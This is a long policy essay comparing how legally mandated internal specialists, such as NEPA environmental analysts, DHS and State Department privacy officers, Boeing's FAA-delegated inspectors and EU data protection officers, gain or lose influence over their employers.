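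Project planners know the practice well. If only one or two effects would trigger a full statement, the team can reduce those effects to avoid writing one, which *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* calls the "tourniquet effect". Mandelker calls mitigated findings agencies' strategy of choice and mentions a claim that agencies use them 90 percent of the time. Neither the statute nor the council's old regulations specifically authorised the practice, but courts accepted it. *Perspectives on NEPA* describes the result as a "somewhat backhanded" encouragement to reduce harm.

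Moving the road can be a real success for the biologist, because the stream survives and the change is made while the road is still being planned. The biologist also has something to offer the manager, since moving the road saves the agency from writing a long document and may prevent a lawsuit. In a dispute over a full statement, the biologist can usually offer only a better chance of winning in court.

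It looks more like evasion from the public's side, because a short assessment gives outsiders such as the angling club less information about the project's effects and the alternatives to it. The finding also rests on a prediction, and Karkkainen pointed out that the Act does not require agencies to check later whether it came true. The new road might silt up the stream anyway without anyone reporting it. Rawlins (2007), in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, argued that such findings had degraded the Act and the protection it offers.

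An agency can also avoid a full statement by not acting at all. Legal Planet noted that an agency might drop useful work, such as managing forests to reduce fire risk, because the work could trigger one.

Judging whether a particular mitigated finding is a success or an evasion therefore depends mostly on facts that nobody has to collect. Karkkainen proposed requiring monitoring after approval and changes to the mitigation if it failed. Later federal guidance affirmed that mitigated findings were appropriate, but urged agencies to set measurable standards for their commitments and to monitor them.

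### The sceptics' evidence and the replies

Many early observers thought impact statements changed little because agencies had already made their decisions. In 1972 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed seven agencies and found that none had made the statements an integral part of its decisions. Other researchers, including two who examined the Corps's water projects, found that the statements were generally inadequate, that agencies wrote them to justify projects, and that they came too late to change the plans easily. Cortner, who collected this evidence, concluded that agencies had complied reluctantly and incompletely.

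In Cortner's summary, the legal scholar Joseph Sax explained this by arguing that agencies prefer the solution most likely to get money from Congress, and that their staff, their consultants and other agencies are unlikely to challenge it. If Sax was right, hiring a biologist would not help much, because the biologist would soon learn which conclusions were welcome.

Andrews gave a more mixed account in *NEPA in Practice* (1976). Agencies had by then produced some 6,000 statements. They had halted some projects and modified others, and having to publish the consequences had made officials ask broader questions. But Andrews saw little change in priorities as a result of the Act for kinds of projects that were inherently harmful, such as dams, highways and nuclear plants. Many of the new environmental offices contained members of the traditional professions under new labels, and most of the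 offices had only an advisory role.

Taylor conceded part of this. Taylor found that benefits came where they cost the project least, which is close to what the sceptics said, and also questioned whether the procedures had ultimately improved the quality of the Corps's decisions. They disagreed over whether the Act could produce more than small changes. Taylor saw environmental analysis becoming part of the Corps's work over time, and better environmental decisions in both agencies. Much of the sceptics' evidence came from the Act's first five years, when many specialists were new to their jobs.

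Caldwell, who had helped to shape the Act, defended it more strongly. He led a collaborative research programme, supported by the National Science Foundation, that found evidence that the Act had influenced agency decisions. He blamed its failures on agencies that had neglected, by accident or on purpose, to include the policy in their planning. Critics could easily discount this as Caldwell defending his own law. Taylor's book mattered partly because Taylor paid Caldwell little attention and still confirmed the main facts.

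The complaint about timing has held up better than the claim that analysts had no effect. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality found that agencies generally began planning long before they began the Act's review. In a 2009 survey of the debate, Biber called the evidence ambiguous and doubted that it would improve. On balance, the evidence suggests that analysts often influenced how an agency built a project and less often whether it built one. Ackerman's *Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service* (1990) describes the Act and the agency as evolving together over twenty years. Such slow change would be easy to miss in a study of individual impact statements.

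### Whether the mechanism weakens as courts defer

Agencies won most of their cases even before *Seven County*. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, an IFP paper that advocates limiting the remedies in these suits, puts their success rate at about 80 percent in cases over full statements. Managers who made concessions were therefore responding to a fairly small chance of a long delay. The greater deference under *Seven County* reduces that chance further, which should weaken the specialists' position.

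The effect probably depends on the objection. The 1973 fish survey at Westway was arguably too thin, but agencies now largely decide how much to study, so a biologist who asked for a second season of sampling would have little legal support. The Corps's 1984 reversal would still be risky, because the Corps dropped its own finding of significant harm without a reasoned basis in the record. Specialists may now have more influence after they have put a finding in writing than when they are asking for money to investigate.

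Deference could also reduce the mitigation behind a mitigated finding. If judges readily accept an agency's statement that the remaining harm is insignificant, a manager can offer the biologist less mitigation in exchange for agreeing to the shorter document.

Hiring would respond more slowly. Biber argued that agencies invest in specialists largely because the agencies' reviews have to survive outside scrutiny, so an agency that expects less scrutiny has less reason to replace biologists who retire. Those who remain still have their training and professional commitments. But Miller, Anderson and Liroff (1976) expected agencies' compliance to depend on the threat of litigation and on skilful oversight by the Council on Environmental Quality, as they wrote in *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making*. The threat of litigation is now weaker, and the council has repealed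 its rules.

Some improvement is plausible. Andrews complained that agencies buried the important effects under description because judges looked at whether they had "considered" every effect. Karkkainen likewise thought that agencies substituted quantity for quality to protect themselves in court. Specialists who spend less time on defensive paperwork could spend more on the two or three effects that matter, if managers still want to hear about them.

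Congress also created pressure in 1986, when it told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses private hydroelectric dams, to give more weight to comments from fish and wildlife agencies. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman found that the commission then imposed more environmental conditions on dams, and that the increase was correlated with greater participation by those agencies. Biber treats this as evidence that one agency can effectively lobby another. However, the study did not account for the possible influence of lawsuits, so it cannot show that the comments would have worked if nobody could sue.

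The number of specialists that agencies employ and the changes to projects between first design and final approval would be better guides to how far the mechanism has weakened than a count of court rulings. Such a count misses the cases in which a manager gives way to avoid a lawsuit.

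## One privacy law in two departments: Homeland Security and State

Environmental analysts gained influence partly because managers feared lawsuits. The E-Government Act of 2002 similarly required agencies to assess privacy risks, but gave them little reason to fear the courts. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how two departments carried out this duty when both wanted to put radio chips in travel documents. The Department of Homeland Security published detailed assessments, while the State Department published a page and a half.

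### The privacy impact assessment

The E-Government Act requires an agency to carry out a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys information technology that handles data about identifiable people. A senior technology official reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes it if practicable.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agency budgets, issued guidance on what a privacy impact assessment must contain in September 2003, five months after agencies were due to start. An assessment must identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the risks, and justify the final design. It must also state what the agency decided as a result, so an analyst could reasonably ask a manager what the assessment had changed.

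Bamberger and Mulligan describe the duty to write privacy impact assessments as roughly modelled on the environmental impact statement. They credit the environmental statement's eventual success to the courts and the Council on Environmental Quality, and found no strong equivalent of either for privacy. Nobody had yet challenged a privacy impact assessment in court. The law did not provide for public comment on drafts, and when an advocacy group asked for drafts about an airline passenger screening system, a federal court let the government withhold them. OMB could have supervised the agencies more closely. But President George W. Bush did not keep its post of chief counselor for privacy, which his predecessor had created, and a policy analyst with little authority handled privacy instead.

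Elected officials had their own reasons to avoid the issue of privacy. Its benefits are hard to see, and a politician who limits data collection may take the blame for the next terrorist attack.

### Two plans for radio chips

The State Department wanted a chip in US passports to make them harder to forge. The chip would hold the details printed on the passport's data page and a digital copy of the photograph, and a machine could read it without contact. The main danger was "skimming", in which a stranger uses a hidden reader to collect the data. An attacker might use skimming to pick out Americans in a crowd.

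Officials at State were discussing skimming by January 2003, according to internal documents released later. Yet the department's 2004 assessment had only seven paragraphs and mentioned neither the radio technology nor any risk from it. The department requested tests of the chip's vulnerability in February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. That same month it proposed a rule that rejected encryption, reasoning that the chip held only what anyone could already read on the data page. The public did not see the assessment until after that proposal. Bamberger and Mulligan thought it quite possible that nobody had carried out a full assessment.

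Public criticism then led the department to change the design. The final rule added shielding to the passport's cover, a code to keep out unauthorised readers, and encryption of the data in transit. The passport came out a year late. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the department never reconsidered whether a radio chip was the right choice, given the cost of the protections it needed.

Homeland Security planned to use similar chips in US-VISIT, its system for recording the arrival and departure of foreign visitors. The department would put the chips in the form that visitors carry, so that scanners at land borders could register people leaving. Each chip would hold only a number linked to a record in the department's database, so a stranger who read it would not see a name or photograph.

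The Department of Homeland Security issued two assessments of US-VISIT in 2004, of 8 and 33 pages. They described how data moved through the system and who could see it, and listed each threat and the measures against it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, praised the department's work as a model for other security systems. The department's chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met with privacy and immigration groups, who asked, for example, how visitors could correct mistakes in their records. Bamberger and Mulligan report that later assessments and the final design took account of these concerns.

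OMB's guidance let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held data only about foreigners. Homeland Security therefore had a weaker obligation than State, which was responsible for a document that American citizens carry, but Homeland Security did the more thorough work and State did very little.

In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, accused Homeland Security of breaking the law by failing to assess US-VISIT's biometric technology and publish the results. In February 2007 the department abandoned the program's chips. Tests had found them unreliable, and Congress's auditors had pointed out that a chip in a form could not show that the person leaving was the person who had arrived. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy assessments greatly helped bring about the scrutiny that ended the plan. That is plausible, but the department's stated reason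 was that the chips would not serve their purpose, and engineers could have discovered that without a privacy review.

### The privacy officer's advantages

The two departments differed most visibly in who was responsible for privacy. The 2002 law that established Homeland Security also required it to have a privacy officer, the first such post Congress had created in the federal government. Secretary Tom Ridge appointed Kelly, who had been privacy officer at the Commerce Department and earlier worked at the technology company DoubleClick. She reported directly to Ridge and served on his senior leadership team.

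Kelly made the post stronger than the statute clearly required. The law required the privacy officer to prepare an annual report to Congress but did not specify whether anyone else could edit it. Kelly argued that she had a right and a duty to report independently, and Ridge supported her. Bamberger and Mulligan, who interviewed her, write that she prevented the department and the White House from editing her office's privacy impact assessments, although her annual report went through a review. When colleagues resisted, she could warn them that Congress and the press would hear about it.

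At State, privacy was one of many responsibilities of the assistant secretary for administration. The career diplomat who held that post left in May 2005, and it stayed vacant for more than a year. Civil servants handled routine privacy work. Some had impressive experience, but none had Kelly's rank. The rules for officials in this position also required them to report to their own department's inspector general, so they had no independent line to Congress.

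Bamberger and Mulligan also emphasise Kelly's staffing. She hired lawyers, technologists and people who had run privacy programmes elsewhere, and she placed privacy specialists both in her central office and in the operating divisions. US-VISIT had its own privacy officer, who could raise problems while the system was still being designed. Privacy offices at other agencies had mostly grown out of units that handled records requests, and their staff knew more about compliance than about technology.

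With Ridge's support, Kelly also set up an advisory committee of privacy and security experts, most of them from companies and universities. The committee met quarterly, chose its own agenda and questioned officials from across the department. Kelly thus had autonomy inside the department and support outside it, much like the environmental analysts Taylor considered most effective.

### What two cases cannot settle

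Two departments with the same statute and the same guidance produced very different assessments, so the duty alone was not enough. It is much harder to say which of Homeland Security's advantages made the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan call their lessons tentative, and the dates in their footnotes weaken part of their explanation. The department announced the advisory committee's first members in February 2005, after both of the US-VISIT assessments they cite. The committee may have influenced later decisions about the chips, but it cannot explain the quality of those two assessments.

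Kelly may have mattered more than the office she held. After she resigned, the post was vacant for ten months. The next secretary, Michael Chertoff, set up a central policy office that took authority from the privacy office, and Kelly's successor, Hugo Teufel, had less expertise in privacy and did less with the role. The statute that created the post had not changed, so comparing the department before and after Kelly's departure is in some ways better evidence than comparing it with State. It suggests that the statute made a strong privacy officer possible but did not ensure one.

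Homeland Security was also new, so Kelly's office developed along with the department's routines. A new privacy officer at State would have had to change procedures that officials had followed for years, and might have achieved much less even with equal ability and the same legal powers.

The programmes differed too. US-VISIT was a large new system for collecting biometric data, and a senator was publicly criticising it. The passport chip was an addition to an existing document, and State was working from international technical standards that may have made the choice of chip seem settled. A longer assessment might reflect only a bigger and more controversial project. Homeland Security's two assessments also predate its formal notice about the chips of July 2005, so the two departments' page counts are not for studies of the same device.

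US-VISIT may have been unusual even within Homeland Security. Bamberger and Mulligan report that the department lacked a compliant assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, the worst figure among the agencies they single out. Congress's auditors also found that it had failed to assess a data-mining tool called ADVISE. The 76 percent comes from a report for the 2006 fiscal year, when Kelly had already left. The privacy office may have declined without her, or it may never have reached most of the department. The underlying numbers are also unreliable, since agencies reported them themselves and State claimed to have assessed 151 percent of its systems.

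Bamberger and Mulligan judge Homeland Security and State mainly by the departments' privacy assessments. State would look better if judged by changes to the passport, which gained three specific protections between the proposed rule and the final one. State had to invite public comment because it was making a formal rule, and outsiders used the opportunity to win these protections. They succeeded only after the department had chosen its technology, but they didn't need a good privacy assessment or a powerful privacy officer.

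Studying other Homeland Security programmes before and after Kelly's departure would help distinguish between these explanations. In the meantime, Bamberger and Mulligan recommended writing more of the privacy officer's independence into law. A bill then before Congress would have given Homeland Security's officer access to all the department's documents and required the department to report any decision to transfer or remove the officer.

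### The 2025 cuts at Homeland Security

A law can require an office to exist without ensuring that it has enough staff to do its work. In March 2025 Homeland Security moved to eliminate every ordinary staff position in three offices that Congress had created to oversee it. The privacy office was not one of them. The three were the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigates alleged abuses by the department's employees; an ombudsman's office that helps people who have problems with the immigration service; and another that inspects immigration detention centres and handles detainees' complaints.

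The fullest account of the cuts is Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by lawyers for three nonprofit organisations that sued the department. It gives one side's case, but much of it relies on the department's own documents and testimony. On March 6 the department told the government's personnel agency that the offices' functions did "not advance the national security mission of DHS". The memorandum that asked Secretary Kristi Noem to approve the cuts came with a list of the offices' legal duties. She approved the cuts on March 20. The next day the department ordered all 309 affected employees, including 147 in the civil rights office, to stop work and told them it was dissolving their offices.

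The department had no plan for carrying out the legal duties without the three offices. Noem had already given her approval when the department's acting general counsel asked an official, Ronald Sartini, to analyse what the offices did. Sartini concluded that all three had been performing functions required by statute.

The nonprofit organisations argued in a federal court in Washington that the department had no power to dissolve offices Congress had established. The judge held three days of hearings in May. *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security’s Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*, a timeline by Democracy Forward, which also represented the plaintiffs, records that the department announced on May 23, the last day of hearings, that it would not abolish the offices. The judge declined to block the dismissals that day but ordered the department to post notices saying that the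 offices remained open and would continue their statutory work. In July the judge denied the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction as moot, and in March 2026 refused to reconsider.

The offices reopened with very few staff. Sartini's plan in May 2025 called for about 23 employees in the civil rights office alone, but by December the department had hired only six full-time employees for all three offices. Officials said the department's proposed 2026 budget would not support more. The proposal cut funding for two of the offices by about 90 percent and eliminated it for the detention ombudsman. Sartini was running all three offices day to day.

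Their work shrank as a result. The detention ombudsman received 12,664 complaints in 2023, mostly through case managers who visited the detention centres. After the department removed the case managers, the ombudsman received 280 complaints in roughly nine months. The civil rights office received nearly 6,000 complaints between March and December 2025 and opened its own investigations into about 4 percent of them. It issued no formal recommendations to the rest of the department during that period.

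The department now concedes that Congress created all three offices and requires each to perform specific functions, according to Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It denies dissolving them and describes a staff reduction followed by a "realignment" around their required work. It also argues that the law does not specify how many complaints the offices must review or how quickly. Public Citizen replies that the department may decide how thoroughly to do the work but not whether to do it, and that the department began to speak of realignment only after Noem had approved the cuts.

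In January 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to rule the dissolution unlawful and order the offices' work to resume. As of June, Public Citizen's page on the lawsuit, *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, listed no decision on that request. Given the timing of the department's reversal, the lawsuit may well have kept the offices in existence, but it had not restored their staff.

The department lost a related case in September 2026 over a plan to halve the staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of Homeland Security. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress had barred the department from "substantially" reducing FEMA's functions and left staffing decisions to the agency. This gave the judge a more specific rule to apply than a list of duties would have. The judge found that senior officials had demanded a plan for the cut over the objections of FEMA's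 own supervisors, and ruled the plan unlawful (Santana, 2026, *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts*). The judge told the two sides to work out a remedy. By then the department had dropped the 50 percent cut, and FEMA had rehired some of the employees it had let go.

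## Company employees with duties set by law: Boeing and European data protection officers

Some employees of commercial companies have duties set by law, as federal analysts and privacy officers do inside government. Certain Boeing engineers and inspectors approve designs and aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and can refuse an approval that the company needs. In the European Union, many companies must appoint a data protection officer, who monitors whether the company obeys privacy law. The officer can only give advice, but the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for giving it.

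### How Boeing employees approve aircraft for the FAA

An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA accepts that its design meets the safety rules and that the finished aircraft matches the design. Congress first allowed aviation regulators to delegate some of this checking in the 1920s. A 2005 rule let whole companies apply to do this work, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel that Congress ordered. Boeing has held an ODA since 2009. The more than 1,000 people in its ODA unit approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft.

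A unit member who inspects a newly built 737 must refuse to sign if the aircraft does not meet the standards, even if an airline is waiting for it. If it does, the member signs and Boeing can move towards delivery. During the inspection, the member is legally distinct from Boeing and must follow the FAA's policies. FAA teams oversee the unit, and FAA rules require Boeing to give its members enough authority and to protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

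The unit member is in a stronger position than the biologist at the Army Corps of Engineers. A dam can go ahead without the biologist's agreement, but Boeing needs the unit member's signature, and the unit member has a personal duty. Boeing still pays the unit member's salary, however, and some unit members also do ordinary work for the company.

### Pressure on the unit and the 2020 law

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and several investigations then examined delegation. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report described an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of the unit members who responded perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions also found signs of undue pressure on the unit's engineers who worked on the MAX.

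The pressure continued after the crashes. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two penalties against Boeing, totalling $1.25 million, for pressure on people doing the regulator's work at the company's South Carolina plant. The larger penalty, of $1,066,655, was partly for structuring their unit improperly. American Machinist reported that this case also covered pressure or interference by managers outside the unit between September 2018 and May 2019. The smaller penalty concerned the inspection of one 787-9 on February 26, 2020, almost a year after the second MAX crash.

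In both cases the FAA found that the unit members had still done their duty by making sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them. That is encouraging, but a regulator is probably more likely to hear about pressure from people who resisted it than from those who gave in.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. The earlier rule against interference was an FAA regulation that applied to the company, but under the Act the supervisor can personally face a civil penalty. Unit members must report interference to a designated office at the company, which must investigate and inform the FAA. The Act also extended federal whistleblower protection to aircraft manufacturers' employees, so a unit member who suffers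 retaliation can complain to the Labor Department.

The Act defines interference in two ways. The first is blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt to improperly influence the unit member. The second is giving the unit member other duties that conflict with the delegated work. The first definition clearly covers a manager who shouts at an inspector to sign, but either definition would be much harder to apply to a manager who says nothing at the time and recommends a smaller raise six months later.

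### What the expert panel found in 2024

The Act also required the expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and the independence of its unit. From March 2023 to February 2024 the panel analysed seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of company documents, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees.

In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs.

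Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently or they received new assignments they had not asked for. Some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

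Despite the new reporting lines, some of the unit's engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones. Boeing also had to audit each engineer's delegated work every year, and the engineer's ordinary company supervisor, who had authority over the engineer's pay and career, took part. The panel thought this could erode the engineer's independence and asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing people outside the unit from the audits.

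A similar conflict affected safety complaints in general. Managers who decided on promotions and discipline might also investigate reports from their own part of the company, which made some employees hesitant to report concerns. Many employees doubted that Boeing's reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager directly. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved concerns raised this way.

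The FAA could also undercut a unit member's decision. FAA employees described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers reached agreements that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who resists pressure inside Boeing, then learns that the FAA has settled the matter with the company, has less reason to resist next time, even if the FAA manager was right on the technical question.

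The panel relied mainly on interviews and did not report how many people had experienced retaliation. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures to protect the unit were working, but Boeing provided none. It is therefore hard to tell whether the 2020 ban reduced interference, or by how much.

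Congress had also tried to change the company's stated values. The Act directed the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics making clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority. Boeing's safety policy of April 2022 called safety its "top priority", but in August 2023 it changed this to "safety is our foundation". The panel acknowledged that it may be hard to regulate how a company puts such a phrase into practice. The general policy in section 101 of the National Environmental Policy Act had a similar weakness. Executive pay was easier to measure, and product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual incentive award for 2022.

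At a hearing in April 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell said the 2020 Act had put the FAA "in charge of these employees" but that interference was still occurring, according to the Office of Senator Cantwell (2024). The panel had given Boeing six months to produce an action plan, and the FAA's administrator cut that to 90 days. That September, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations and committed to tracking each one, according to its announcement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

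### The 2025 penalty

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft had left the factory without four key bolts. The FAA then examined production at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and a supplier's factory in Wichita, Kansas, and found hundreds of quality system violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

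In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines totalling $3,139,319 for the quality violations, actions related to the blowout, two unairworthy aircraft that Boeing had presented for certification, and interference with the ODA unit. According to the agency, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

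The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the unit member signed. It also did not describe the other employee as a supervisor, and the 2020 ban applies only to supervisors. A colleague worried about a deadline can also put heavy pressure on an inspector, even with no authority over the inspector's pay. The older rule against interference still applied to Boeing as a company, and the FAA's proposed fines were all against the company.

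Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalty and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024 under FAA oversight (Michigan Public, 2025). It paid the full amount in January 2026. Boeing and the FAA did not disclose the payment until September, when they confirmed it to Reuters (Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*).

Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66.5 billion, so the fine equaled about 25 minutes of sales. The FAA said it had fined Boeing as much as the law allowed, which suggests that the fine was low because of limits set by Congress, not leniency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of the company, called the fine inadequate and said Boeing could easily absorb such sums as a cost of doing business. His criticism seems fair, because a manager comparing the fine with the cost of late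 deliveries would have little financial reason to leave the inspector alone.

The FAA has much more influence over Boeing through its control of production and approvals. After the blowout, it briefly grounded the MAX 9 and capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, a limit it lifted in October 2025. It had earlier taken back from Boeing the final step of issuing airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In July 2026, after months of reviewing Boeing's production quality, the agency said the company could again issue them for all aircraft of both types. Because the FAA can slow deliveries far more than one inspector can, Boeing's managers have a commercial reason to protect the unit's independence. However, the FAA imposed the cap after a widely reported accident, and an inspector under pressure on an ordinary day cannot count on a similar response.

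### The European data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Articles 37 to 39 set out when an organisation must have a data protection officer and what protection the officer gets. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, summarised these rules in a report on a survey of officers and their employers (EDPB, 2024).

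Almost all public bodies need a data protection officer. A company needs one if its core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of sensitive information such as health data or criminal records. A hospital group or an advertising firm that tracks people across websites would normally need one. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor, and several companies can share one.

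Article 38 requires the company to involve the officer properly and in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and to provide the resources the work requires. The company may not tell the officer how to do the work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and can hold other jobs in the company if these do not create a conflict of interest.

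Under Article 39, the officer informs and advises the company, monitors its compliance and cooperates with the regulator. Suppose an insurer wants to use customers' medical records to predict who will make a claim. The company has to assess the risks to privacy and ask for the officer's advice. The officer might conclude that the plan is unlawful and tell the board so in writing. The board can still go ahead, but the warning would be in the company's files if the regulator investigated.

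The GDPR thus gives data protection officers some of what Nuala O'Connor Kelly had to negotiate for herself as Homeland Security's privacy officer, but it does not give them a veto.

### Disputes over dismissal and conflicts of interest

The ban on dismissing an officer covers only dismissal for doing the job, so an employer could claim another reason. German law goes further by requiring just cause to dismiss an officer whom the company was legally required to appoint. In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a country may add such protection.

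Leistritz, a German company, made the head of its legal team its data protection officer in February 2018. It gave her notice that July, saying that a reorganisation would move its legal and data protection work to an outside provider. She sued, and the lower German courts found the dismissal invalid because the reorganisation did not count as just cause. The Court of Justice held that a country may protect officers even from dismissals unrelated to their work, as long as the protection does not undermine the GDPR's aims. A rule that made a company keep an officer who was unqualified or failed to do the job would undermine those aims.

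The German rule requires the company to show a sufficient reason for the dismissal. Without it, the officer would have had to show that the company was punishing her for her advice and that the reorganisation was an excuse. An officer in a country without such a rule has the GDPR's narrower protection and whatever ordinary employment law provides.

The second ruling concerned a data protection officer at the German company X-FAB Dresden who also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023). The company removed him as officer in December 2017 at the request of the regional privacy regulator, which thought the two roles incompatible. He sued, and the lower German courts sided with him, according to a summary on Mondaq.

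The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2023) again allowed the German rule on just cause and explained when an officer has a conflict of interest. A conflict may exist if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, since officers would then be reviewing their own decisions. National courts must judge this case by case. *Two hats, many clashes?*, a commentary by the law firm Matheson, gives chief operating officer and chief technology officer as common examples of conflicting roles. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for X-FAB, finding that chairing the works council was typically incompatible with serving as data protection officer.

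The X-FAB dispute shows that a rule meant to protect an officer's independence can also help an employer remove that officer. As chair of the works council, the officer was arguably more independent of management than most employees, but the council also made decisions about employees' data that he would have had to check. The reason for his removal may have been good, but a company that wanted to remove an awkward officer would have a motive to look for a conflict in the officer's other duties, especially if the company had assigned those duties itself.

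Regulators can also fine a company that creates such a conflict. In April 2020 the Belgian privacy authority fined Proximus, a telecoms company, €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed its compliance, risk management and internal audit departments. The officer ran those departments and so could not independently check how they used personal data.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 37 to 39. Proximus had a turnover of more than €5 billion, so the maximum would have exceeded €100 million. Two percent of Boeing's 2024 revenue was about $1.3 billion. European regulators can thus impose far larger fines for interference than the FAA could in 2025, but the Belgian authority fined Proximus only a small fraction of the maximum.

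### What officers and employers reported

In 2023, 25 privacy authorities examined how data protection officers were faring, most of them by questionnaire. They received 17,490 responses, 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from officers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) warned that organisations may have described their compliance too favourably. Its headline figures are medians of the national results, so small and large countries count equally.

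In the median country, about 14 percent of respondents said their officer received instructions on how to do the job, which Article 38 forbids. The share was above 20 percent in eight countries. Reports of dismissal or other punishment were much rarer, ranging from zero to 4.35 percent depending on the country. The low figures could mean that the ban on such punishment works, that some officers avoid confrontations, or that employers did not describe what they had done as punishment.

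Data protection officers had uneven access to top management. They most commonly reported to it once or twice a year, and in four countries 30 percent or more of respondents said that nobody expected the officer to report to top management at all. An officer who meets the board only once a year can do little about a product that managers design and launch between meetings.

Some data protection officers belonged to top management. In seven countries, more than 20 percent of respondents said theirs did. This position gives officers a hearing, but it may also involve them in making the decisions they are supposed to check independently. Up to 15 of the authorities identified likely conflicts of interest or risks to officers' independence.

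On average, about 61 percent of organisations said they followed their data protection officer's opinions "very well", while about 47 percent of officers said the same. Most of the remaining officers chose "good", so the survey does not suggest that companies routinely ignore their advice. But in the median country, only about 35 percent of respondents said the organisation always documented its reasons for departing from the advice. If the board overrules an officer without giving a written reason, the officer has less evidence to show a regulator later.

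Private organisations were more likely than public bodies to report that their officer had sufficient resources. In surveys by authorities that covered only private organisations, 91 percent of respondents on average considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66 percent in surveys that covered only public bodies. These surveys came from different countries, so national differences could explain part of the gap. In Belgium, where one authority surveyed both sectors, 61 percent of public sector respondents and 33 percent of private sector respondents reported insufficient resources. The pattern resembles the one Konisky and Teodoro found in pollution and water law and suggests that a profit motive does not necessarily leave a statutory officer worse off.

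In the median country, only 47 percent of officers with a budget managed it themselves. One authority pointed out that an officer might hesitate to criticise an organisation that could cut the officer's budget in response.

The EDPB, a board of regulators, called the results of its survey "encouraging" overall when it announced *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most officers reported that they had the means to do their work and did not receive instructions, though too many lacked the means or did receive instructions. This seems a fair reading of the replies, but the survey measured officers' working conditions and opinions, not whether they had prevented harmful uses of data. It also did not compare their companies with similar ones that had no officer.

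### What the employer still controls

A statute can require an employee's approval before a company acts. Boeing's unit members can withhold such approval, and this power works best when they can compare an aircraft with a written standard. A data protection officer often has to judge whether a company's reasons for using someone's data outweigh the risk to that person, which leaves managers more room to disagree. A safety researcher at an AI company would need both a law requiring approval before a release and a standard clear enough to justify refusing it.

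A statute can also make open retaliation risky for the employer, because a threat to an inspector or a letter dismissing an officer has a date, an author and perhaps a witness. The cases at Boeing and Leistritz began with such events. A missed promotion is harder to trace to a safety decision, because the employer can usually give several other explanations. Unit members described this sort of treatment to the panel, and a ban on blatant interference does little to prevent it.

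Germany's just-cause rule eases the problem of proof for dismissals, and a law could extend it to pay and assignments. For example, the law could require a company to justify any cut to a unit member's pay in the year after the member refuses an approval. This would probably also protect some weak performers. A regulator could instead set the pay of delegated employees, but it would need to know their work almost as well as their supervisors do.

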